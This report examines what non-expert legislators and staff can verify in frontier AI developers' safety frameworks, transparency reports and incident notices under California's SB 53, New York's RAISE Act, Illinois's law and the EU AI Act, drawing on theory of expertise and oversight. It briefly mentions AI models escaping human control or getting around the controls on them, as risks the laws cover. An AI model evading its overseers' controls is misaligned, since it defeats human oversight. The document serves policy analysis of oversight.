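# What a legislature without technical experts can verify about frontier AI developers

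## What lawmakers are asked to judge, and what it means to check a claim

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a handful of companies train them. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require these companies to write safety plans, report on new models and notify the authorities of serious incidents. The state laws require the plans to be public, while in the European Union the companies generally submit them privately to the regulator. Most of what the companies file is their own account of themselves. Legislators and their staff have to judge that account, but most of them have no training in AI and no equipment for testing a model. Someone who has a duty to supervise developers but no technical means of doing so is a lay overseer.

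Suppose an aide to a California legislative committee has three days to write a memo on a developer's report, which concludes that a new model poses "low catastrophic risk". SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from human control.

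By Friday the aide can find out whether the developer published the report on time, whether it contains the parts the law requires, and whether the reported tests match those the developer promised in an earlier plan. With some months and the power to demand documents, the committee could also learn whether the developer's staff ran the tests at all, and what they wrote to each other about the results. The aide cannot establish from the documents alone, by Friday or any later date, whether the risk really is low.

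The deadline is realistic, because committee staff had about as long to analyze SB 53 itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes a text dated 5 September for a hearing on 11 September. Staff warned in it that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### The parties and their documents

The US state laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature sets developers' duties but does not receive most of their filings. Developers publish some filings on their websites and send others in confidence to a receiving agency, which in California is the Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law and takes reports from developers' employees. Outside evaluators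 are companies, institutes or government bodies that test a model, usually with the developer's permission.

Four documents pass between these parties. A safety framework is the developer's published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It describes which abilities in a model would count as dangerous, how staff will test for them, and what the company will do if it finds them. The developer chooses the content. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a framework is closer to a promise than to proof of compliance with a rule.

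A transparency report comes out with each new model, often as part of a longer "system card". Some of it is plain product information, such as the release date and the languages that the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The aide's sentence about low risk would stand in this part. Whether such reports will hold meaningful information or drift into boilerplate is one of the open questions in a think tank's guide to the law, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

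An incident notice is a short report that a developer files with the state after something has gone wrong. In California, the notice is not public. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether the event arose from the developer's internal use of the model.

An audit report is the written opinion of an outside party that has examined the developer against stated criteria. If the criteria cover only whether a company followed its own framework, the audit does not confirm that the framework is good or that the model is safe. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet objections.

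That deletion bears on "trust but verify", a phrase used throughout the debate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, set out principles in that spirit, including robust ways to verify safety claims independently. SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put the report's recommendations into law. From here on, to verify a claim means to reach a well-founded judgement on it without relying on the word of whoever made it. A statement that something is safe, or has been done, is only an assurance until someone can verify it.

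### Four kinds of check

How far a claim can be verified depends on the kind of claim. The following four sentences are invented, but they resemble ones that developers publish.

A developer might claim, "We published this report on the day we released the model." To verify this, an aide needs an existence check, which means finding out whether a required document or notice appeared by its due date.

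A developer might claim, "We tested the model against every threshold in our safety framework." An aide can check this claim against the developer's report by counting the thresholds covered in each document. This is a comparison check, which tests whether two statements, or a statement and a known act, agree.

A developer might say, "Our safety committee reviewed the results before it approved the release." No public information shows whether the committee met, but a records check can establish this from minutes, messages, test logs or witnesses.

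A developer might claim that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Only a technical check, in which someone examines or tests the model or its safeguards, provides direct evidence about this claim.

This report uses four working categories to compare laws. They do not come from the statutes or from the scholars discussed below. The costs in the table are rough estimates for one claim.

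| Check | Skill | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Knowing the due date | Minutes to hours | A public website, or an answer from the receiving agency |
| Comparison | Careful reading, some help with jargon | Hours to days | Both statements, including older versions |
| Records | An investigator's or lawyer's training | Weeks to months | Internal files and witnesses, by consent or legal compulsion |
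| Technical | Specialists in AI testing and in the hazard itself | Weeks or longer | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off, and computing power |

The easy checks also have gaps. An existence check works only if the overseer knows when the document is due. A transparency report is due on the day of release, which everyone can see. The deadline for an incident notice depends on when the developer discovers the incident, so if the agency has received no notices, that may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. Comparison fails when a developer promises only to "take appropriate measures", because no later act can contradict that promise.

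A legislature can carry out records checks that an aide alone cannot. Committees of Congress, for example, can hold hearings, take depositions and issue subpoenas. Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with legal authority could therefore ask for the full text.

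A single claim can require several checks. A claim of "low catastrophic risk" implies that an assessment exists, that it followed the framework, that staff carried it out as described, and that its conclusion is right. An overseer who finds a failure in any of the first three has good reason to distrust the conclusion, but the conclusion can still be wrong when all three hold.

### Why the difficulty is more than ignorance

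Technical expertise alone would not solve the aide's problem. A computer science professor would understand the transparency report and could point out a weak or missing test, but would have only the same document as the aide. The developer holds the model, the test logs and the results it left out of the report. Even a specialist with full access might give a hedged answer, because there is no settled method for evaluating AI. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

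The aide must then decide whom to believe, and philosophers have studied that decision. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied more hopefully that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have other grounds for thinking those reasons are good. Goldman's novice faces two experts who disagree and can draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

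An expert's arguments are of limited help to a layperson because most of their steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can judge whether they are true. Exoteric statements are those a layperson can check. Judging how strongly the steps support the conclusion also takes a specialist. A novice can still observe how two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The aide is worse off than Goldman's novice because a transparency report has one author and no opponent. A committee can supply the opponent by calling a critic to testify.

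Agreement from other experts looks stronger, and Goldman shows with a piece of probability theory when it counts for nothing. Let L stand for "the risk is low", D for the developer's judgement that it is low, and E for an outside evaluator's agreement. The weight of the two opinions together is

P(D and E | L) / P(D and E | not L) = [P(D | L) / P(D | not L)] × [P(E | D and L) / P(E | D and not L)]

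The left side is how many times more likely the aide is to hear both opinions if the risk is low than if it is not. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer would announce low risk in 95% of cases where that is true and in 60% where it is false. The first bracket is then about 1.6, and an aide who was 50% confident that the risk is low becomes 61% confident. If an evaluator reads the developer's summary and agrees 90% of the time, whether or not the risk is low, the second bracket is 1 and the aide stays at 61%. If the evaluator instead runs separate tests, and would agree in 90% of true cases but only 30% of false ones, the second bracket is 3 and the aide's confidence rises to 83%.

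An aide will never know these figures, but can ask what the evaluator saw and did without relying on the developer, which determines the second bracket. The same question applies to credentials and ratings, which Goldman treats as another form of agreement among experts.

An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence for a novice to get. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The difference shows that conclusions were related to who paid for the study, but not which group was wrong, since companies may choose to study their better drugs. A developer reporting on its own product has an obvious interest in how it is judged, so the aide has reason to discount the statement, but not to believe the opposite. A bias shared by a whole field is harder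 for an outsider to spot.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Some developers' claims can be checked this way too. If a company states that users cannot get around a safeguard and a teenager does so in a week, the aide can see without an expert that the claim was false. The claim that catastrophic risk is low can hardly be checked this way. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, 19 years in 20 would still pass without one, so a year without a catastrophe gives the aide almost no evidence about whether the chance was 5% or 0.1%.

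Goldman's own verdict was mixed. Novices can sometimes identify the better expert, and often they cannot.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures had this problem long before AI, mostly with government agencies that knew more than the lawmakers who supervised them. The usual terms for describing it come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain, and seek a remedy, and then responds to their complaints.

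The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a Congressional Research Service handbook for members of Congress and their staff, uses annual budget hearings as its example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm is from 2014, when CNN and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed a law.

The Congressional Research Service considers the handbook's lessons generally applicable to private companies too, but they fit AI developers imperfectly. Veterans knew they were waiting, whereas someone who uses an AI model sees only their own exchanges with it, not the developer's test results. The developer's own staff are best placed to raise the alarm, and SB 53 protects those whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. The incident notice is more unusual because it requires the developer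 to raise the alarm about itself.

McCubbins's later paper with Arthur Lupia, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), explains when a legislator should believe an alarm. It describes three sources of information about a better-informed agent: direct monitoring, which takes time and effort; the agent's own report, which the agent may slant or withhold; and knowledgeable third parties, who may have interests of their own. When the agent is an AI developer, its frameworks, transparency reports and incident notices all count as the agent's own report.

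In their model, an informed party tells the legislator that a proposal is better or worse than the status quo, and may lie. With probability *v*, a verifier then reveals the truth, and a liar who is caught faces a penalty *t*. The expected penalty for lying is therefore *t* × *v*, and a lie is worthwhile only if it gains more than that. Four things help the legislator learn from the message: a penalty for lying, a real chance of verification, shared interests, and actions that take effort or money, which are more informative than statements alone. In ordinary cases no single one is strictly necessary, but without any of them the legislator learns nothing.

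The four checks determine *v*, which varies widely between sentences of a transparency report. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. A false publication date would almost certainly be discovered, so the expected penalty is close to whatever the court would impose. If the chance that anyone tests a claim about biological weapons is one in a hundred, the expected penalty for lying about it is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Damage to its reputation could cost the company far more than the fine, but that cost must also be multiplied by the chance of being found out.

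## What each law makes developers disclose, and to whom

A lay overseer can check a developer's account only against what the developer had to put in writing, so the exact wording of each law's duties matters. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The European Union AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them.

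The three state laws are closely similar. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the Californian law, shares whole paragraphs, including the definition of catastrophic risk, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European rules differ in letting the regulator see much more than the public does.

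| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
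| Filed in confidence | Incident notices; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, every two years | Disclosure statement, every year | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident notices | The European Commission's AI Office |
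| Deadline for incident notices | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

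### Which companies the laws reach

All three state laws count the computing power used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning. A company's revenue may be public, but outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power it used. An aide who finds no transparency report on a company's website therefore cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was never covered by it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

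As a simpler remedy, New York and Illinois require each large developer to file a disclosure statement that gives its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Each state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. An aide can read the list in a minute, and if a well-known company is missing, the committee can ask it whether it trained a model above the threshold.

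New York opened its registration in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office that runs it is new, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before incident notices could start to arrive. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

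Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not have to publish a safety framework. The main civil penalty in all three states applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that files nothing breaks the law but does not face the million-dollar fine. Other laws may still apply to it.

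### What a safety framework must contain

A large developer must cover ten topics in its framework. Four of them follow a model towards release:

- the thresholds at which its abilities would count as dangerous
- the safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches them
- the review before the developer releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards

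The other topics are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models. That last topic includes the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

The topics are the same in every state, but the required description differs. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. For example, a company might write, "We set capability thresholds using expert judgement and review them regularly." That arguably describes an approach, but it would be hard to defend as a detailed account of how the company handles thresholds, because it specifies no threshold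 or test.

Law firms give different impressions of how closely New York's law matches California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from Wiley, finds marked differences elsewhere in the act. Morrison Foerster is right that the transparency report requirements match, almost word for word, but it overlooks the phrase "in detail" in New York's framework requirement. New York's attorney general could use that phrase to argue that a vague framework doesn't comply. No court has ruled on that argument because the law is not yet in force.

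Earlier versions of California's SB 53, including the one the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, would similarly have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators replaced that wording with the current list of approaches.

Even New York's version only requires developers to describe their own choices in detail. No state law sets a threshold, names a test, specifies a safeguard or fixes a minimum amount of outside evaluation. A company could describe in detail a testing programme that most specialists would consider weak, and its framework would still meet the statute. New York's office could make the rules more demanding, because it may adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. California and Illinois gave their receiving agencies no comparable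 general power.

### The duty to follow it, and the freedom to change it

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply carries the same maximum penalty as never publishing one. The duty to comply makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable. If a company promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model before release, and then releases one without that test, the attorney general can sue without proving that the model was dangerous.

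The laws punish a company for breaking its commitments but do not require those commitments to be precise, except to the extent that New York's demand for detail does. A company that fears penalties therefore has a reason to write vague commitments, which are almost impossible to break.

Developers may also change their frameworks without anyone's approval. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company dropped its promise of outside testing on 1 March, released a model without it on 5 March and published the revised framework on 30 March, an aide comparing the documents on 10 March would see a broken promise. By April, the company would reply that it had changed the framework before the release.

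The statutes do not settle whether a company that has changed its framework must follow the old version until it publishes the new one. The company could argue that the law gives it 30 days to publish a change it has already made. The attorney general could answer that a company must both publish its framework and comply with it, so the published version binds the company until it posts a new one. None of the three laws requires developers to keep old versions online, so an aide who wants to compare promises over time should save a dated copy of each framework.

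### What a transparency report must contain

The state laws are most prescriptive about simple product facts. Before or when it releases a new model, every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An aide can check without help that all seven items are there, but they contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

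Large developers must also include the summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluation described earlier, plus a fourth summary of other steps they took to follow the framework. The laws set the topics but let developers decide what to write about them. For the third summary, a developer could comply by writing only "No outside evaluators took part." Because the summaries cover assessments made under the company's own framework, a risk the framework leaves out may never appear in the report.

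An aide can still find gaps by comparing the tests reported in a summary with those the developer promised in its framework. Illinois makes this somewhat easier by requiring the four summaries in a machine-readable format, which lets software search them and compare them across companies, though it doesn't make the results more accurate.

Developers also have some control over when a report is due. A new report must accompany a "substantially modified" model, and the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a modification is large enough. If a company updates a model without publishing a report, the aide should check that description first, because the company may be following a narrow rule it wrote itself.

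Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which the laws define as making it available to third parties for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one.

Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule in writing. A California official who has received nothing for more than three months must therefore check whether the developer has set a different schedule before concluding that a summary is late. In New York, the state office must agree to any different schedule.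 The Illinois wording leaves it unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates.

### When the clock starts for an incident notice

The reporting forms in New York and Illinois must cover the same four points as California's. In all three states, members of the public can report incidents. The agencies must review developers' notices but may choose whether to review those from the public.

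The deadlines differ in length and in what starts them. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word, so a company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its internal inquiry ended. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An investigator can use emails and logs to check when that was, and a slow inquiry does not delay the start of the 72 hours. New York also allows 72 hours, starting either from that same point or from a "determination" that an incident occurred, but its law does not specify which applies when the two fall on different days.

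If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Legislators normally learn about incidents much later, through annual summaries that combine cases and remove names. Those summaries begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

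No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they implement and comply with their frameworks. All three states use the same wording. It applies to any statement, so on its plain terms it covers a blog post or a company's testimony to a committee as well as a transparency report.

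The laws do not define "materially". In other areas of law the word usually limits liability to errors important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement, so a wrong date in a footnote would rarely qualify. "Misleading" can cover statements that are literally true. For example, a company may have misled its readers if it reports nine tests that its model passed and leaves out a tenth that the model failed.

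The exception protects a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest statement with no reasonable basis is not protected.

Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and six months later outside scientists show that it does. The announcement was false, but the company has not broken the law if it believed the claim after careful testing. This exception does not apply if messages show that its own staff had found the weakness before the release. The scientists' result is therefore not enough to settle the case, and the attorney general also needs to check the company's records to find out what it knew.

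Claims about procedure, such as a claim that a safety committee reviewed the results, are easier to test because an investigator can disprove them from internal records without examining the model. For a claim about what a model can do, someone must first carry out a technical check. The ban therefore helps a lay overseer most with claims about what people in the company did.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. The New York and Illinois acts create no right for private citizens to sue over violations. California's SB 53 lets employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents sue a developer that breaches its whistleblower protections. Its $1 million cap applies to each violation, so a developer could owe more than that for several false statements.

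### Which Illinois duties wait until 2028

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes "certain obligations", including the audit, as starting in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the start of "many substantive compliance obligations" in that year. A company relying on the second description might conclude that it need do little in 2027.

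Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for two duties that start later. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first such audit requirement in a state law.

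Everything else starts in 2027: transparency reports, incident notices, summaries of internal-use assessments, the ban on false statements, protections for employees who report problems, and the disclosure statement. During 2027, a large developer must summarize the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California. That framework would meet the Illinois definition, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

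### The European Union, South Korea and China

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies with the act.

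The Code prescribes more than the state laws do. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk in its framework. Its report on each model must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report must also include random samples of test inputs and outputs, so that the regulator can see some raw material and doesn't rely entirely on the company's summary.

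Most of this goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. A committee aide in California can read a company's full framework, apart from redactions, while an aide in the European Parliament may have only a summary of the company's European framework. An AI Office official has far more evidence than either aide.

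Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties or gives misleading answers to a formal request for information. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover is $600 million. With the one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery from the earlier example, the expected fine is at most $6 million, compared with at most $10,000 in California.

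South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the European approach on a smaller scale. Developers of models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and meet further criteria must assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

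China requires companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The accompanying standard sets numerical tests. In one, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. An official can easily check these figures, but the tests mainly cover prohibited content, not catastrophic risk. Separate cybersecurity rules require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours.

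### The federal position

No US federal law requires frontier developers to publish or file comparable documents. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that licensing now existed in practice.

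This arrangement gives government specialists a chance to test models but gives legislators almost nothing to read. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

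Three proposals in Congress would put federal oversight into law. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
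- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

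None of the three would override stronger state laws, a rapid change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte that would have suspended state rules for three years. Obernolte then sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's original version would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state regulation.

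Federal rules could change where filings go, because the state laws let developers follow equivalent federal rules instead once the state has designated them. In California and New York, this substitution covers incident reporting. New York would still require a copy of each federal notice, but California's SB 53 does not, so California might never receive a notice sent to the federal government. Illinois would let federal rules replace its whole act, provided they also required equivalent independent audits.

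## The view that public commitments and penalties for false statements are enough to start with

California first tried a stricter law. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a state board to oversee frontier models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts that critics also objected to the bill's new liability for harms and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. SB 53 dropped all three provisions. Its supporters argue that a legislature that cannot yet judge the technology should start by making companies write down what they do and penalising false statements, then use what it learns to write better rules.

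Bommasani and colleagues laid the groundwork for this view in the California report of June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends it more fully. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, is an author of the Carnegie report. Because of this overlap, the later endorsement adds little to the earlier one on Goldman's reasoning about agreement between experts. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings. An aide should therefore judge the argument by its steps rather than by the number of its supporters.

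### From a promise to a penalty

Before SB 53, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily committed to test their models and adopt safety protocols. A company could drop such a commitment when a rival pulled ahead, and lose only goodwill. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, presents the bill as a way to turn those commitments into legal duties and create "a level playing field". According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the final bill and noted that it largely matched the company's existing practice. The law changes little for such a company until it wants to do less, because it must then publish the change and justify it.

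Anyone can also save a published framework and compare it with what the company does next. In early 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, did this and accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that disclosures often go to the public as well as to an agency, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm and governments have few staff to look for it. Rival companies have the specialists to read a report critically and a commercial reason to do so. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which a company that departs from good practice stands out, provided that outsiders can verify the disclosures.

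Employees can see things inside a company that outside readers cannot. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says a major success of the law is that staff can now report false statements and framework violations to the authorities. If a company punishes a protected employee for such a report, the employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill.

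Supporters also have a constitutional reason to ask for facts. Bommasani and colleagues note that US courts are more likely to uphold a requirement that companies publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that compels a subjective judgement. A list of the tests a company ran fits that description better than a rating of catastrophic risk, and is more useful to a lay overseer.

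### Why supporters would not write stricter rules yet

Ziosi and colleagues write that AI changes so fast that an early response "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while a late one could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma over evidence because it produces evidence for later laws while companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions.

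The law's computing threshold shows how a technical rule can become outdated. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in October 2025 that it would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than similar American ones. More efficient training methods could also let a company build a more dangerous model below the threshold. A statute that required particular safety tests would have the same problem with each test.

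But the history that Bommasani and colleagues draw on also gives reasons to act early. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. The underlying weaknesses remained as the network grew, and by then the early design had become hard to change.

Weak disclosure rules can become entrenched too. From 1966, US cigarette packs had to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger wording, and weaker federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. The risk of entrenchment is therefore a better reason to make rules easy to revise than to make them undemanding. SB 53 provides for an annual review of its definitions, but not of what companies must disclose.

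### When companies disclose without being forced

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who know the quality of their products will voluntarily disclose it if buyers can check their claims, a result known as unravelling.

In a simple example, ten developers have models with safety ratings from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), one at each rating. Each developer knows its own rating and can either publish it at no cost or stay silent. It cannot publish a false rating, because readers would check. Readers know all this and assume that a silent developer has the average rating of those still silent.

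| Developers still silent | Rating readers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

If no developer publishes, the better half gain by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent developers falls, which gives the best of those remaining a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and outsiders can infer that it is the worst from its silence.

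The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, scored 14 major AI developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against those risks. Developers may have withheld some of this information to protect trade secrets. The low scores support the case for a legal duty to publish, but such a duty would not give legislators a way to check the published claims.

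In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel examined what happens when claims are free to make and nobody can check them, which economists call cheap talk. If all ten developers want the highest possible rating, all ten will claim to be a 10, and readers will still assume 5.5. Claims can convey some information when the two sides' interests are closer. Suppose ratings can take any value from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and a developer wants to seem exactly one point safer than it is. In a standard version of the model, it can credibly convey at most whether its rating is above or below 3.

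Readers who hear "low" will assume 1.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 3, and readers who hear "high" will assume 6.5. A developer at exactly 3 would like to pass for a 4, which is 2.5 points from both guesses, so it has nothing to gain by switching messages. Developers below 3 do better with "low", and those above 3 with "high". If a developer wants to seem at least 2.5 points safer than it is, no message is credible. A company whose sales depend on a reputation for safety may well want to exaggerate by that much.

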